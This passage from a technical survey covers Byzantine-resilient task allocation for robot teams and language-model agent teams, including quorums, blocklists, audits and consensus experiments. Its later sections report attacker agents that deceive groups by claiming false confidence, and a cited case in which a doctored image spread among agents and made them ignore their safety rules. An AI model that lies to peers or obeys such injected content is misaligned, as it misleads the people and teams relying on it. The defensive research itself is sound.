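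No agreement protocol can prevent this, with or without signatures, because D has told everyone the same thing. Lamport and colleagues state that a solution guarantees only that everyone uses the same value, which may be meaningless if the source is faulty. They advise measuring anything important with several independent devices and then agreeing on all the readings.

This works for facts that several agents can observe. In Zhao and colleagues' foraging swarm, for example, other robots go to look for a reported food source before the swarm accepts it. A score is harder to check because, as Gandhi and colleagues note, no robot can tell what another robot's sensors are showing.

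Agreement still helps in one respect. Because all the agents have the same false figure of 20, they assign each task to exactly one agent, and the others know that D promised to do task 2. If task 2 isn't done, they all blame D.

### Lost votes and jamming

Protection against liars makes a team more dependent on its messages. With a quorum of three out of four, an agent needs to hear from two of its three peers. If the network drops half of all messages independently, one try succeeds half the time, and four tries succeed 98.9 per cent of the time. In Lott and Honary's burst model with the same average loss, four tries in quick succession succeed only about 70 per cent of the time.

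These figures assume that D cooperates. If D is silent, A, B and C each have to hear from both of the others. With independent loss, the chance that a given agent does so within four tries is about 88 per cent. The chance that all three do is 68 per cent, because six links have to work. It takes ten tries to raise that chance above 99 per cent. PBFT needs a quorum twice for each decision.

A failed attempt delays agreement but does not cause disagreement. *Wireless Streamlet* (2026), a protocol for small radio devices, handles lost messages this way. It divides time into epochs. A vote lost in one epoch counts as undelivered for that epoch, and the devices can try again in the next.

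A jammer can stop the protocol. Castro and Liskov promise only that their service will resume after such an attack, and it may give no replies until then. A jammer with an ally inside the team needs to do very little: if it blocks A while its ally D stays silent, B and C are one short of a quorum. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a study of agreement in robot swarms, warns that malicious robots can time their actions to exploit faults in others in this way.

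A larger team can tolerate both liars and honest agents that are out of contact. If a team of n agents has up to f liars and c such honest agents, its quorum can be at most n − f − c, and any two quorums must share more than f members. These two conditions require n to be at least 3f + 2c + 1. Tolerating one liar and one jammed agent therefore requires six agents, with a quorum of four. No team is large enough if the jammer can block everyone, or can split the network so that neither side has a quorum.

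The team's behavior without a quorum matters more than how often it lacks one. In the ring that splits into two halves, bidding continues on each side and the total is 23. An agreement protocol stops, which is better if the team already has a plan to follow and much worse if it has none. The old plan is therefore a sensible fallback, and the designer can install a first plan before launch. Falling back to bidding lets the team respond faster to new tasks, but it also lets an attacker get around the protection. D's ally can jam the team until it gives up on agreement, and then D can bid 100 for task 1.

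## Cheaper safeguards than full agreement

A team that bids instead of running an agreement protocol can still limit what D gains from a bid of 100. Its members can check bids before recording them, ignore or exclude agents that misbehave, or choose a plan that still works if some agents prove useless. Some of these safeguards can also catch D when it tells every agent the same lie, which Byzantine agreement cannot do.

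### Checking bids and finished work

The simplest check is an upper limit on bids. No score in the running example is above 10, so every agent can discard any higher bid without asking the others. D can still bid exactly 10. It then loses the tie with A for task 1 but wins task 2, B takes task 3, and C is left with task 4. The total is 23 if D does its task and 20 if it does nothing. Without a limit, a bid of 100 for task 1 reduced the total to 21 or 19, so the limit adds only one or two points.

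Agents can set tighter limits if they know where D is and how it calculates its scores. Suppose a task is worth 20 points minus one for every metre of travel, and the others see D 18 metres from task 1. D's score should be 2, while a bid of 12 would mean it was 8 metres away. If their measurements can be off by a metre, they have to accept a bid of 3, but they can reject a bid of 12.

Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, tested rules of this kind on simulated robots that report sightings of a moving target. A robot accuses the sender of a report in any of four cases:

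- The sighting was too far away for the message to have arrived so soon. Messages travel at most 4 metres per time step and robots see about 0.9 metres, so a two-step-old report can't describe a target more than 8.9 metres away.
- The receiver was close enough to see the target and did not.
- The receiver sees the target in a place it could not have reached since the reported sighting.
- Two reports from the same sender put the target in places too far apart for its top speed.

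The last rule adapts easily to bids. If D bids as though it were beside task 1, and one second later bids as though it were beside task 4, thirty metres away, at least one of the bids is false. But Wardega and colleagues did not test auctions, so it is unknown how many false bids such rules would catch.

If D's score also depends on its battery charge, the other agents can again calculate only an upper limit, which is D's score with a full battery. Strict checks can also make the result worse. If B wrongly rejects A's bid of 10 for task 1, both agents do the task and the total is 22, the same as if the message had been lost.

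None of these checks shows whether D does the task it wins. Other agents can inspect the work, but they have to travel to it. If they inspect one in five of the tasks reported as finished, chosen at random, they have about an 89 per cent chance of catching an agent that fakes ten tasks. Inspection works for a delivered parcel, but a searched sector may look the same as an unsearched one. It also comes after the failure, so it helps most when somebody can still do the task.

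### Discarding extreme values

Agents that measure the same thing can spot a suspicious value by comparing it with the others. The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, uses this idea to let honest agents agree on a number even when up to F agents lie. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) describes three steps that each honest agent repeats.

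1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of that value and the ones that remain.

Suppose A, B and C measure the wind at 8, 9 and 10 metres per second, and D reports 100 in every round. With plain averaging, the honest agents' estimates jump to 31.75 after one round and keep rising towards 100. With W-MSR, F = 1 and equal weights, A discards the 100 and averages the rest to get 9. B and C each discard both 100 and 8 and get 9.5. A then approaches 9.5 over the next few rounds. D can influence where the team settles between 8 and 10, but can't push the result outside that range.

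The honest agents are certain to agree if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust at all times. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for every two non-overlapping groups of agents, either all members of one group have at least r neighbours outside their own group, or at least s agents across the two groups do.

The condition rules out groups that ignore each other. Suppose eight honest agents form two groups of four, and each agent has links to the rest of its group and to one agent in the other group. One group starts at 0 and the other at 1. With F = 1, every agent discards the only value that differs from its own, so the groups never agree. Wardega and colleagues describe W-MSR as needing a network that stays connected after losing any 2F agents. This network meets that requirement, so the requirement does not guarantee agreement.

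Checking every pair of groups takes too long in a large team. Lee and Panagou prove that it is enough if every honest agent always has at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half the team rounded down. With one liar (F = 1), that is five neighbours in a team of eight and all three in a team of four. Their model assumes that a lying agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, which rules out equivocation, and moves like an honest agent.

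W-MSR is useful for estimating the conditions that go into scores, such as the wind, but it does not work for choosing the winner of a task. All four agents measure the same wind, so a reading far from the others is probably wrong. Their scores are supposed to differ, though, and the highest honest bid is an extreme value. If B applied the discard rule to bids for task 1, it would discard A's 10 and keep the task. A would keep it too, and the total would be 22. An auctioneer that ignored the highest bid for every task would stop one liar, but when everyone was honest it would pass over the best agent, which might be the only one able to do the job.

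### Blocking agents after an accusation

Agents that check each other will make accusations, and liars can make them too. If A says D skipped task 1 and D says A is lying, B and C may have no evidence of their own. In that case, Wardega and colleagues' decentralized blocklist protocol blocks both A and D.

Each agent signs its accusations and passes on everyone else's, so that all honest agents eventually have the same set. The protocol assumes that honest agents never accuse each other, so every accusation involves at least one liar. Each agent then selects the largest possible set of accusations in which no agent appears twice, called a maximum matching, and blocks every agent in it. Each selected accusation involves a different liar, so f liars can get at most f honest agents blocked.

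In an example with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, robots 1 and 6 invent sightings of the target. Robots 0 and 5 travel to the false locations and find nothing, so 0 accuses 1 and 5 accuses 6. Robot 3 can see the real target and accuses both 1 and 6. The matching links robot 3 with 6 and robot 0 with 1, so the swarm ignores sightings from those four and trusts 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3 still follow the target and pass on messages.

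The honest agents block every liar only if, for every group of k liars, at least k honest agents have accused someone in the group. If one honest agent has accused two liars and nobody else has accused either, one of the two may go unblocked.

Blocking an honest accuser sharply lowers a small team's total. In the running example, blocking both A and D leaves B and C to do tasks 1 and 2 for a total of 16, compared with 24 if the team blocks only D. Letting A take a task that nobody else wants raises the total to 19. D can cause this loss deliberately by accusing A, but D is then blocked too and can't remove a second honest agent the same way.

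The protocol also needs a fixed team with identities issued by a trusted authority, and a network that can still carry messages to every honest agent if the liars refuse to forward them. The assumption that honest agents never accuse each other is probably the hardest to satisfy in task allocation. If B breaks down on the way to its task and A accuses it, the team blocks both, although both are honest. A missing completion report can't count as evidence against an agent, because the network may have lost the report. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work.

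They simulated three jobs and, where possible, compared the results with W-MSR.

| Job | Honest robots | Lying robots | Blocklist | W-MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 200 | 100 | Almost no error once the robots had blocked every liar | With F = 100, news of the target did not spread; with F = 15, the liars kept their influence |
| Synchronising clocks | 100 | 45 | Normal error after about 400 steps | With F = 45, clocks did not update; with F = 10, the liars shifted them |
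| Estimating positions | 120 | 50 | Low error once the robots had blocked every liar | Not applicable |

The paper gives two different times for when the robots had blocked all the liars in target tracking, about step 200 and about step 400. W-MSR did badly partly because the swarm accepts a change only after F + 1 honest robots observe it, while with the blocklist one unblocked observer is enough.

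Until the honest agents block a liar, its messages have their full effect. In the clock test, the false times were 1,000 steps ahead, and errors grew that large before the blocking was complete. An auction team would also have to delete the blocked agent's bids and reopen the tasks it had won. If accusations don't reach everyone, agents can end up with different blocklists. C might block A and take a task A had claimed, while B still treats A as the winner.

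### Auditing robots and shutting down those that fail

A blocked robot can still drive around and get in the way. The RoboRebound system, by Gandhi and colleagues, shuts the robot down instead. Each robot carries two small trusted chips, one between the sensors and the main computer and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. The chips keep a running hash of everything that passes through them, and the robot regularly asks its neighbours for an audit.

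1. The robot sends an auditor its log of sensor readings, messages and motor commands since the last audit.
2. The auditor checks the log against the chips' hashes, which exposes any entry that the robot has changed or left out.
3. The auditor runs the robot's control program on the logged inputs and compares the results with what the robot did.
4. If they match, the auditor sends a token that expires after a set time.

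The chip that controls the motors shuts the robot down unless it has fresh tokens from at least f + 1 other robots, where f is the maximum number of compromised robots. At least one of the robots issuing tokens must therefore be honest, so compromised robots can't keep each other running. Gandhi and colleagues call the guarantee bounded-time interaction, because a compromised robot can misbehave only until its tokens expire.

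This would also let agents check scores that depend on private readings. If D's chip certifies its battery level and position, B can recalculate D's bid from them and refuse a token if the bids differ. But Gandhi and colleagues tested the system on flocking robots, not on an auction.

The chips cost about €3.16 each, and one runs 106 lines of code while the other runs 145. Gandhi and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the work would take up about 6 per cent of one chip's capacity and 17 per cent of the other's. They simulated flocks of 16 to 324 robots, and the load on each robot levelled off in large flocks because each robot deals only with those in radio range.

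In one test, 25 robots headed for a destination, and after 15 seconds an attacker took over one of them. The compromised robot broadcast false positions in the other robots' names to make the path look blocked. Without RoboRebound, the flock stayed away from the destination. When the robots used RoboRebound, the compromised one soon failed its audits and shut down, and the rest ended up roughly where they would have been without an attack.

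A flock recovers once the false messages stop, but in an auction D's bids would still count after D was shut down, unless claims expired or the agents bid from scratch in every round, as they do in IACA.

Jamming can make the safeguard shut down honest robots. With f = 1, A needs tokens from two of B, C and D. If D refuses, a jammer can shut A down by cutting it off from either B or C until its tokens expire. The method also requires a control program that always gives the same output for the same input, and chips that the attacker can't break into. All the chips share a secret key, so an attacker who extracted it from one robot could forge tokens for any other. A chip certifies what a sensor measured, which may be wrong if someone has tricked the sensor.

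### Making false reports cost something

In the robot swarm of Zhao and colleagues, the deposits that stop invented identities from gaining votes also reduce a liar's influence over time. The robots store their reports and token balances on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of. Each report requires a deposit of at least a third of the robot's tokens. The vote on a reported food source takes place once deposits reach the minimum required of robots holding two thirds of all tokens. Since losing voters forfeit their deposits, a robot that always deposits the minimum and always loses has 13 per cent of its tokens left after five votes and less than 2 per cent after ten.

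Zhao and colleagues simulated 15 robots, one to five of which lied about where a food source was. The error in the agreed position stayed low regardless of how many robots lied, and was lower than with W-MSR or plain averaging. The extra security required more measurements, because robots had to visit each reported source to confirm it. The other two methods needed only 10 to 15 measurements in total.

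In another test, one robot lied and the other 14 had wheel and sensor faults of varying severity. The liar gradually lost all its tokens, while robots with mild faults gained some, so the token balances helped distinguish malicious robots from faulty ones.

The robots could vote in the same way on whether a task had been done, but not on a private score. A team might require a deposit with each winning bid and return it once other robots had confirmed the work, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They report that the shared record can tolerate nearly half the robots being Byzantine if the network is perfectly synchronised, but only about a third otherwise.

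### Planning for useless agents without finding them

A team can also assume that up to t agents are worthless and plan for that without trying to identify them. In *Byzantine Game Theory*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer study how to choose a team from agents who report their own skill. One application they mention is auctions, where malicious bidders may win an item and walk away.

Their main example has four boxes labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4. One may be empty, the others contain the amounts on their labels, and a player may open one. Any fixed choice might be the empty box, so it guarantees nothing. Tossing a fair coin between the first two boxes guarantees an average of 3.5. The best method chooses among the first three with probabilities 35/131, 40/131 and 56/131, which guarantees an average of about 4.27. Adding the fourth box lowers this to 4.18. When no box is empty, a player using the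 best method wins 6.41 on average, compared with 8 for always opening the first box.

When choosing one agent, the best method considers the i highest claims and gives each a probability in proportion to 1 divided by the claim. If v1 is the highest claim, v2 the next, and so on, the guaranteed average is

(i − t) / (1/v1 + 1/v2 + … + 1/vi)

The team uses the value of i greater than t that gives the largest result. Among the candidates, a higher claim has a lower probability of being chosen, so D gains little by exaggerating. If D bids 100 for task 1 and t = 1, the team chooses randomly between D and A, and D wins one time in eleven. The expected score for the task is about 9.1 even if D does nothing. When everyone is honest, the method chooses between A and B and scores about 9.5 on average, compared with 10 for always choosing A.

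If the choice can't be random, taking the highest claims remains the best option. A player who may open three of the four boxes can guarantee 12 by opening those labelled 8, 7 and 5, because at worst the 8 is empty. Choosing at random with the right probabilities raises the guaranteed average to about 12.6. But if t is at least as large as the number of agents chosen, all the chosen agents could be worthless, and only a random choice guarantees anything.

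Random choice protects the team only if the attacker can't predict it. In replicated planning with a shared random seed, D knows the seed and can work out the result in advance. The agents would need to jointly generate a random number that no member could predict or control. The method also chooses one group from a list of single claims, so its guarantee doesn't cover matching several agents to different tasks.

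*Distributed Attack-Robust Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Planning* (Zhou, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2019) covers attacks that disable the sensors of up to α robots at each step but leave them able to relay messages. The planner first selects the α actions that are most valuable on their own, at most one per robot, as bait for the attacker. It then assigns actions to the other robots greedily, as if the bait robots did not exist.

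Suppose one drone can watch targets 1, 2 and 3, and another can watch either targets 1 and 2 or target 4. A plan that ignored attacks would send the second drone to target 4, so the team would watch four targets, but only one if it lost the first drone. With α = 1, the first drone is the bait, so the second watches targets 1 and 2. The team then watches three targets, and at least two after any single attack.

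Zhou and colleagues prove that the result after the worst attack is at least (1 − ν)/2 of the best possible. The number ν measures how much the robots' contributions can overlap, from 0 when they can't overlap to 1 when a robot may add nothing to what the others do. The guarantee is therefore at most half of the best possible result, and it is zero in the drone example, although the plan works well there.

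The robots form groups whose members can all hear one another, and each group plans separately, so the method works even when the network is split. In the first version, each group prepares for all α attacks, which wastes robots. An improved version reduces the waste by comparing values with robots up to three hops away. In simulations with up to 100 robots, planning took 0.5 to 15 milliseconds, 10 to 100 times faster than the centralised version, and the robots covered nearly as many targets.

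The planner relies on truthful reports of what each robot can see, so the guarantee doesn't cover robots that send false reports. The planner also needs spare capacity, which the running example lacks, since assigning a second agent to one task would leave another uncovered.

### Secret bids can still be false

*Privacy-Preserving Multi-Robot Task Allocation via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Alsayegh, Vanegas and colleagues) describes a way for competing robots to divide tasks without revealing their scores. A robot hides a number by splitting it into shares and giving one to each participant. For example, it can hide 10 by choosing a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 10 and sending each robot a different point on it. Any two robots can recover the 10 by combining their points, but one point alone reveals nothing when the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Robots can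 also add hidden numbers without revealing them. Each robot adds the shares it holds, and the result is its share of the total.

In each round, every robot secretly chooses the task whose score exceeds its current price by the most. The robots jointly check whether they have all chosen different tasks, and if not, they raise the prices of the contested ones. Alsayegh and colleagues ran the auction on small computers over Wi-Fi and on two mobile robots. By their formula, four robots that repeat the check five times need 80 rounds of communication per auction round just to generate random numbers, which would be slow on a network that loses messages.

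The auction keeps scores secret if fewer than half the robots are corrupted and the corrupted ones still follow the protocol. It doesn't check whether the scores are true, and secrecy interferes with other safeguards. B can't check D's bid against D's position, and because each robot learns only its own task, the others can't tell who was responsible for a task left undone.

### Which failures each safeguard covers

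Most of these safeguards still need signed messages, because otherwise an outsider could make accusations or cast votes in a member's name. None of the safeguards replaces information that the network loses.

| Safeguard | Failures it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limits on bids | Greatly exaggerated bids, forged or false | Lies below the limit |
| Recalculated bids | False bids based on facts that others can observe | Private readings, such as battery charge |
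| Checks on finished tasks | Winners that skip their tasks | Tasks that leave no evidence |
| W-MSR | False readings of something that all agents measure | False bids |
| Blocklist | Any misbehaviour that honest agents can detect reliably | Harm done before the block; mistaken accusations |
| RoboRebound | False bids, equivocation and skipped tasks by a reprogrammed robot | Harm done before shutdown; jamming that shuts down honest robots |
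| Token deposits | False reports that others can check; invented identities | Private scores |
| Random choice of agents | Up to t agents that win and do nothing | An attacker that can predict the choice |
| Bait and greedy assignment | Up to α blinded robots | Lying robots; teams with no spare capacity |
| Secure multi-party auction | None; it protects the bidders' privacy | False bids, which become harder to check |

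## Task allocation among language-model agents

Software agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also divide work. One might search for documents while another writes code and a third checks the result. Their messages can fail in the same ways as robots' messages. But the messages are mostly free text, the agents score tasks by judgment rather than calculation, and an agent may answer the same question differently each time.

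### How these teams assign work

Most teams have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the job and sends the parts to sub-agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes sub-agents as carrying out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. This resembles an auction with a single auctioneer and no bids, so the team depends on the orchestrator's judgement and honesty.

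Agents can also choose their own tasks. In the simulation described in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025), agents post their recent actions, plans and observations to a shared channel and choose tasks based on what they read there. Each message expires after one step, so old plans don't mislead anyone. But an agent that misses a message gets no later copy unless the sender posts again.

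Bidding would work as in Contract Net, with the orchestrator as manager, but none of the experiments described below tests this. The closest design deliberately duplicates the task by having several agents each do all of it, then picks the best answer.

### Opinions as scores, and plans that vary

A robot's bid has a fixed format, but a language-model agent can bid in ordinary language, and "I can take the database part" might mean task 2 or tasks 2 and 3. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) lists this kind of ambiguity among the causes of communication errors between language-model agents.

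A robot calculates its score from quantities such as distance and battery charge, so another agent with the same inputs could repeat the calculation. A language-model agent just writes down a number when asked how well it would do. Suppose C sincerely rates itself 11 for task 1 when its true score is 3. Under CBAA, C wins task 1, A takes task 2, B takes task 3 and D takes task 4, and the total falls from 28 to 23.

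Scores from different models may not be on the same scale. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), eight honest evaluators, each a different model, rated the same answers out of 100, and one wrong answer received scores from 17 to 94. These evaluators judged other agents' answers rather than their own abilities, but an auction that compared such scores directly would favour whichever model tends to give the highest scores.

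The agents' answers also vary from run to run. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, put the same ten school maths questions to the same mix of seven agents in several runs. Before the agents exchanged any messages, their average accuracy ranged from 63 to 71 per cent, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the models' output. Turning off random sampling would reduce this variation, but an update to the model or a rounding difference between machines can still change an answer.

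Replicated planning can therefore fail when a language model does the planning, even if every agent has identical inputs. If A's model returns the plan worth 28 while the others' models return the one worth 29, the total is 21, the same as when A had a stale entry. If each of the four models independently finds the best plan nine times in ten, all four find it about 66 per cent of the time.

Agents that discuss a plan do not reliably agree on one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any of them, every message arrived, and the group had 50 rounds. Only 41.6 per cent of the 600 runs without liars ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen, and most failed groups ran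 out of time. Simple programs could solve the problem in one round by all adopting the lowest starting number.

Berdoz and colleagues used two fairly small models. The larger succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. More capable models may do much better, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Delegated work when messages fail

Few studies measure what happens to delegation when messages go missing or arrive damaged. The closest is *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. Because the researchers fixed each agent's role in advance, the trials show whether delegated work still succeeds after a bad message, but not how often two agents take the same task.

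One study compared three ways of organising a team of agents. In a line, work passes from a planner to a worker, a verifier and then a deciding agent. In a supervised team, a supervisor delegates to a worker and checks the result. The third design adds a spare path to the line, so that the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent. When the researchers damaged, delayed or removed one message, the team with the spare path completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for the line and 3.2 per cent for the supervised team.

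The spare path helped so much partly because it was free of the fault and carried a copy of the evidence made before the damage. In a separate test of protective measures, recovery failed when the same fault reached every path, as it would if one network carried them all.

The spare path made almost no difference when the missing message was the request telling the worker what to do, the equivalent of a lost award. In three of the five groups of tasks, every run that would otherwise have succeeded failed, because the worker never started. In the administration tasks, 55 to 95 per cent of such runs still succeeded, depending on the model and the team's structure. Having the orchestrator wait for an acknowledgement and resend the request if none arrives would address this directly, as it does in a robot auction.

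Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Of the failures with full records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message's content was missing and zero when the final evidence never arrived. In one run, a message lost three required fields but remained readable, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. The failure rates therefore partly reflect strict scoring.

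Changing the team's structure to the spare-path design rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of the failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 per cent.

### Experiments with bad agents

In the experiments on Byzantine language-model agents, every message arrives, but some agents are unreliable by design. The experiments test whether a group finds a good answer or agrees on a number, not whether it divides a list of tasks.

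Zheng and colleagues report that a team of seven agents could tolerate six malicious members, or 85.7 per cent of the team. The "malicious" agents were copies of a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, that had not been told to lie, and the honest one was GPT-4o-mini. For each subject, the researchers picked ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The group's final answer was right on 70 to 90 per cent of the maths questions, depending on which agents could communicate with each other, and on 10 to 90 per cent of the safety questions.

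The maths result is less surprising than it sounds, because an ordinary majority vote would often have worked. Before any discussion, at least 63 per cent of the seven agents had the right answer, or 4.4 agents per question on average. Even if the honest agent was always right, on average more than three of the six "malicious" agents were also right.

Zheng and colleagues then tested a harder case, using other models, in which all six weaker agents started with the wrong answer. A small program, trained on questions with known answers, estimated each agent's confidence from the activity inside its model. Agents adopted the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence. The group was right on all ten questions in both maths and safety, however the agents were connected. When agents instead stated their own confidence, the group was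 right on 90 to 100 per cent of the maths questions but only 20 to 40 per cent of the safety questions.

If a voting rule lets one confident agent outvote six others, an attacker can exploit it by claiming full confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that gave a poor answer and claimed full confidence. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, about 61 per cent of the agents were initially right, but after the confidence vote the group's majority was wrong on every problem.

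Their alternative, called Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each agent repeats four steps:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It asks its own model to score every answer it receives, as well as its own.
3. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest.
4. It asks its model to revise its answer using those that remain.

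The third step borrows from W-MSR, the averaging method that discards extreme values. Six rounds with seven agents take 91 model calls. On the same problems, the group's majority was right 77 to 83 per cent of the time. On problems from another mathematics competition, with four copies of the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers, the majority was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the confidence vote.

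In that last test, the four strong agents had answered every problem correctly before the discussion, so they would have done better by ignoring everyone. Honest agents also did not always end up with the same answer. In one arrangement on AIME 2025, their majority was right on 77 per cent of problems, but the strong agents averaged only 67 per cent. Dividing tasks requires every honest agent to follow the same plan, so a correct majority is not enough. Lee and colleagues tested only seven or nine agents and one kind of attack, and they warn that an overconfident agent may throw away correct answers.

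In Jo's system, DecentLLMs, some agents write answers and others judge them. Each judge scores every answer on five criteria and shares its list of scores with the other judges. A program then combines the lists for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median, which a few extreme scores can't move far.

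DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting schemes built around a leader. Jo did not run those schemes but assumed that each would accept an answer a third or halfway down the ranking. In a separate example with eight honest judges, the system chose a correct answer with six lying judges but the attacker's with seven. The attacker's answers contained advertisements, which made them easy for honest judges to mark down.

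### Why six bad agents in seven does not break the one-third bound

Under the 3f + 1 rule, seven agents without signatures can tolerate at most two liars. Zheng and colleagues present their result as exceeding this limit, but the two figures measure different things.

The bound applies to information that only the sender has. When D and B gave A conflicting reports of D's score, A could not calculate which was true. A can check a maths answer, however, by working through the problem itself. One capable agent can therefore reject six wrong answers, though it could also have found the right one without any messages. It has no such way to check battery levels misreported by six agents.

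The classical problem also requires the honest agents to agree, which is trivial when there is only one. The experiment instead measures how often the group is right on ten chosen questions, against weaker models that weren't trying to defeat it. A method can score well on that test and still fail every time against a particular attacker, and Lee and colleagues found such an attacker.

A team can tolerate more bad agents when it can check their work. If tasks 1 to 4 are programs to write and each has a test, the team can reject a faulty program however many agents vouch for it. But the tests run only after the tasks are awarded, so the team can't use them beforehand to check D's private score for how well it will do task 2.

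### Whether classical guarantees apply to agents that vary

Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Chu argues that classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents. According to Chu, those guarantees assume that agents are deterministic and that others can verify what they do, whereas a language model's output varies and its reasoning is hidden. They also assume a fixed, known number of Byzantine agents, but in practice one compromised agent can corrupt others.

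Variation in a language model's output does not by itself break the protocol's guarantees. When agents relay their rows of scores, the protocol has to deliver the same rows to everyone. A row can come from a formula, a language model or a random draw, as long as each honest agent sends one row and sticks to it. The guarantees do require honest agents to follow the protocol's steps exactly, and a language model that counts the votes itself may not.

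*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes an experiment in which 15 honest agents, running a small model, tried to agree on an integer while other agents tried to split them. In theory, a suitable algorithm can handle up to seven liars in such a group. With two liars, the honest agents agreed in zero to eight of ten trials, depending on the settings, and more rounds did not reliably help. When an ordinary program removed the highest and lowest proposals before the models saw them, the agents agreed in all ten trials at every setting tested with two liars.

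Anand and Pappas conclude that the failures don't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists. The models still chose the final numbers, so the filter's success was measured rather than proved. The filter also worked partly because the liars pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes values. It might have missed liars that stayed among the honest values.

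The table shows which of the earlier methods depend on repeatable output.

| Method | What has to be repeatable | Use with language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and sequence numbers | Nothing the model writes | Works unchanged |
| Relaying rows or counting a quorum | The steps of the protocol | Works if an ordinary program carries them out |
| CBAA | The agent's own score during the auction | Works if the agent asks its model once and stores the score |
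| Replicated planning | The planner's output | Fails if the model plans; works if a fixed program does |
| Recalculating a bid | The score | Fails unless the score comes from a formula |
| Auditing an agent by rerunning its program | Every output | Can cover the program around the model if the log records the model's output as an input |

Chu's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that agreement protocols guarantee nothing once more than f agents are Byzantine, and language-model agents can corrupt each other through ordinary messages. Chu cites an experiment in which one doctored image, given to one agent, spread to more than a million others and made them ignore their safety rules. Agents that run the same model are likely to be vulnerable to the same attack, so f is hard to estimate. Chu suggests mixing models from different developers, which makes it harder for one attack to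 work on every agent. But, as with Jo's evaluators, different models can give very different scores for the same work.

Chu also credits Jo and Park with a proof that no classical protocol can make varying agents robust, but their DecentLLMs paper contains no such proof. DecentLLMs relies on a classical protocol to deliver the same answers and scores to every judge, and on most of the judges being honest.

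### Keeping the model out of the decision

A designer can let the language model propose scores and have an ordinary program do the rest of the task allocation.

1. Every agent receives the same numbered list of tasks.
2. Each agent asks its model once for four whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The program treats anything else as no bid.
3. The program adds the agent's name, the version of the task list and an expiry time, then signs the row and sends it.
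4. The agents' programs relay and compare the rows until all the honest agents have the same table.
5. Each program runs the Hungarian method with a fixed tie rule, and passes only the resulting task to its model.

If the rows hold the true scores, all four agents find the plan worth 29. A's model might give a different score if asked again, but this does no harm because A plans with the row it published. A team that trusts its members can skip the relaying and compare hashes instead.

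Some experimental systems already use parts of this design. DecentLLMs makes its judges return scores in a fixed format, and a program calculates the winner and breaks ties by comparing hashes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tests what agents lose when they communicate briefly. Its agents choose which facts to send by identifier, and a relay program copies the values into the message, so the model can't misquote a number. In another version, the agents report probabilities and a fixed formula combines them. Having a program copy the values also suits bids that refer to measured facts, such as an agent's remaining budget.

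A fixed format also exposes some of the silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found. If a bid must contain all four scores, the receiving program can reject a bid with only three, and a signature over the whole row reveals whether anything was removed later. Neither check helps if the model leaves out something the format does not require.

Language-model agents need to verify identity as carefully as robots do. They increasingly communicate through shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent messaging. An access token shows only that its holder may connect to a service, so a bid that an orchestrator passes on still needs the bidder's own signature. In DecentLLMs, every agent has its own pair of keys for signing and checking messages.

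Chu cites a preliminary analysis of Model Context Protocol servers in which 43 per cent had login flaws that let someone reuse a token without permission. An attacker who did so could act under a legitimate name.

As with robots, signatures do not stop D from exaggerating its scores, and an overconfident language model can do so without lying. The other agents could instead rate D from a record of its finished work, and a program could take the median of their ratings. This would stop D from setting its own score, but it needs a record that D cannot alter and an honest majority of raters. None of these studies has tested it for dividing tasks.

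## Testing an allocator before relying on it

An allocator that does well in published comparisons can still fail in a team with different radios, tasks and enemies. The designer therefore has to decide what the system must withstand, then test the finished system against those conditions.

### Writing down the claim

Nobody can test a claim that an allocator is "robust". A testable claim for the running example might read:

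- Loss: links drop up to a quarter of messages, singly or in bursts, and may cut off one agent for up to ten seconds.
- Liars: at most one of the four agents is Byzantine.
- Authentication: every bid, release and completion report carries its sender's signature and a sequence number.
- Common inputs: the agents hold the same task list and member list, but may score tasks from different data.
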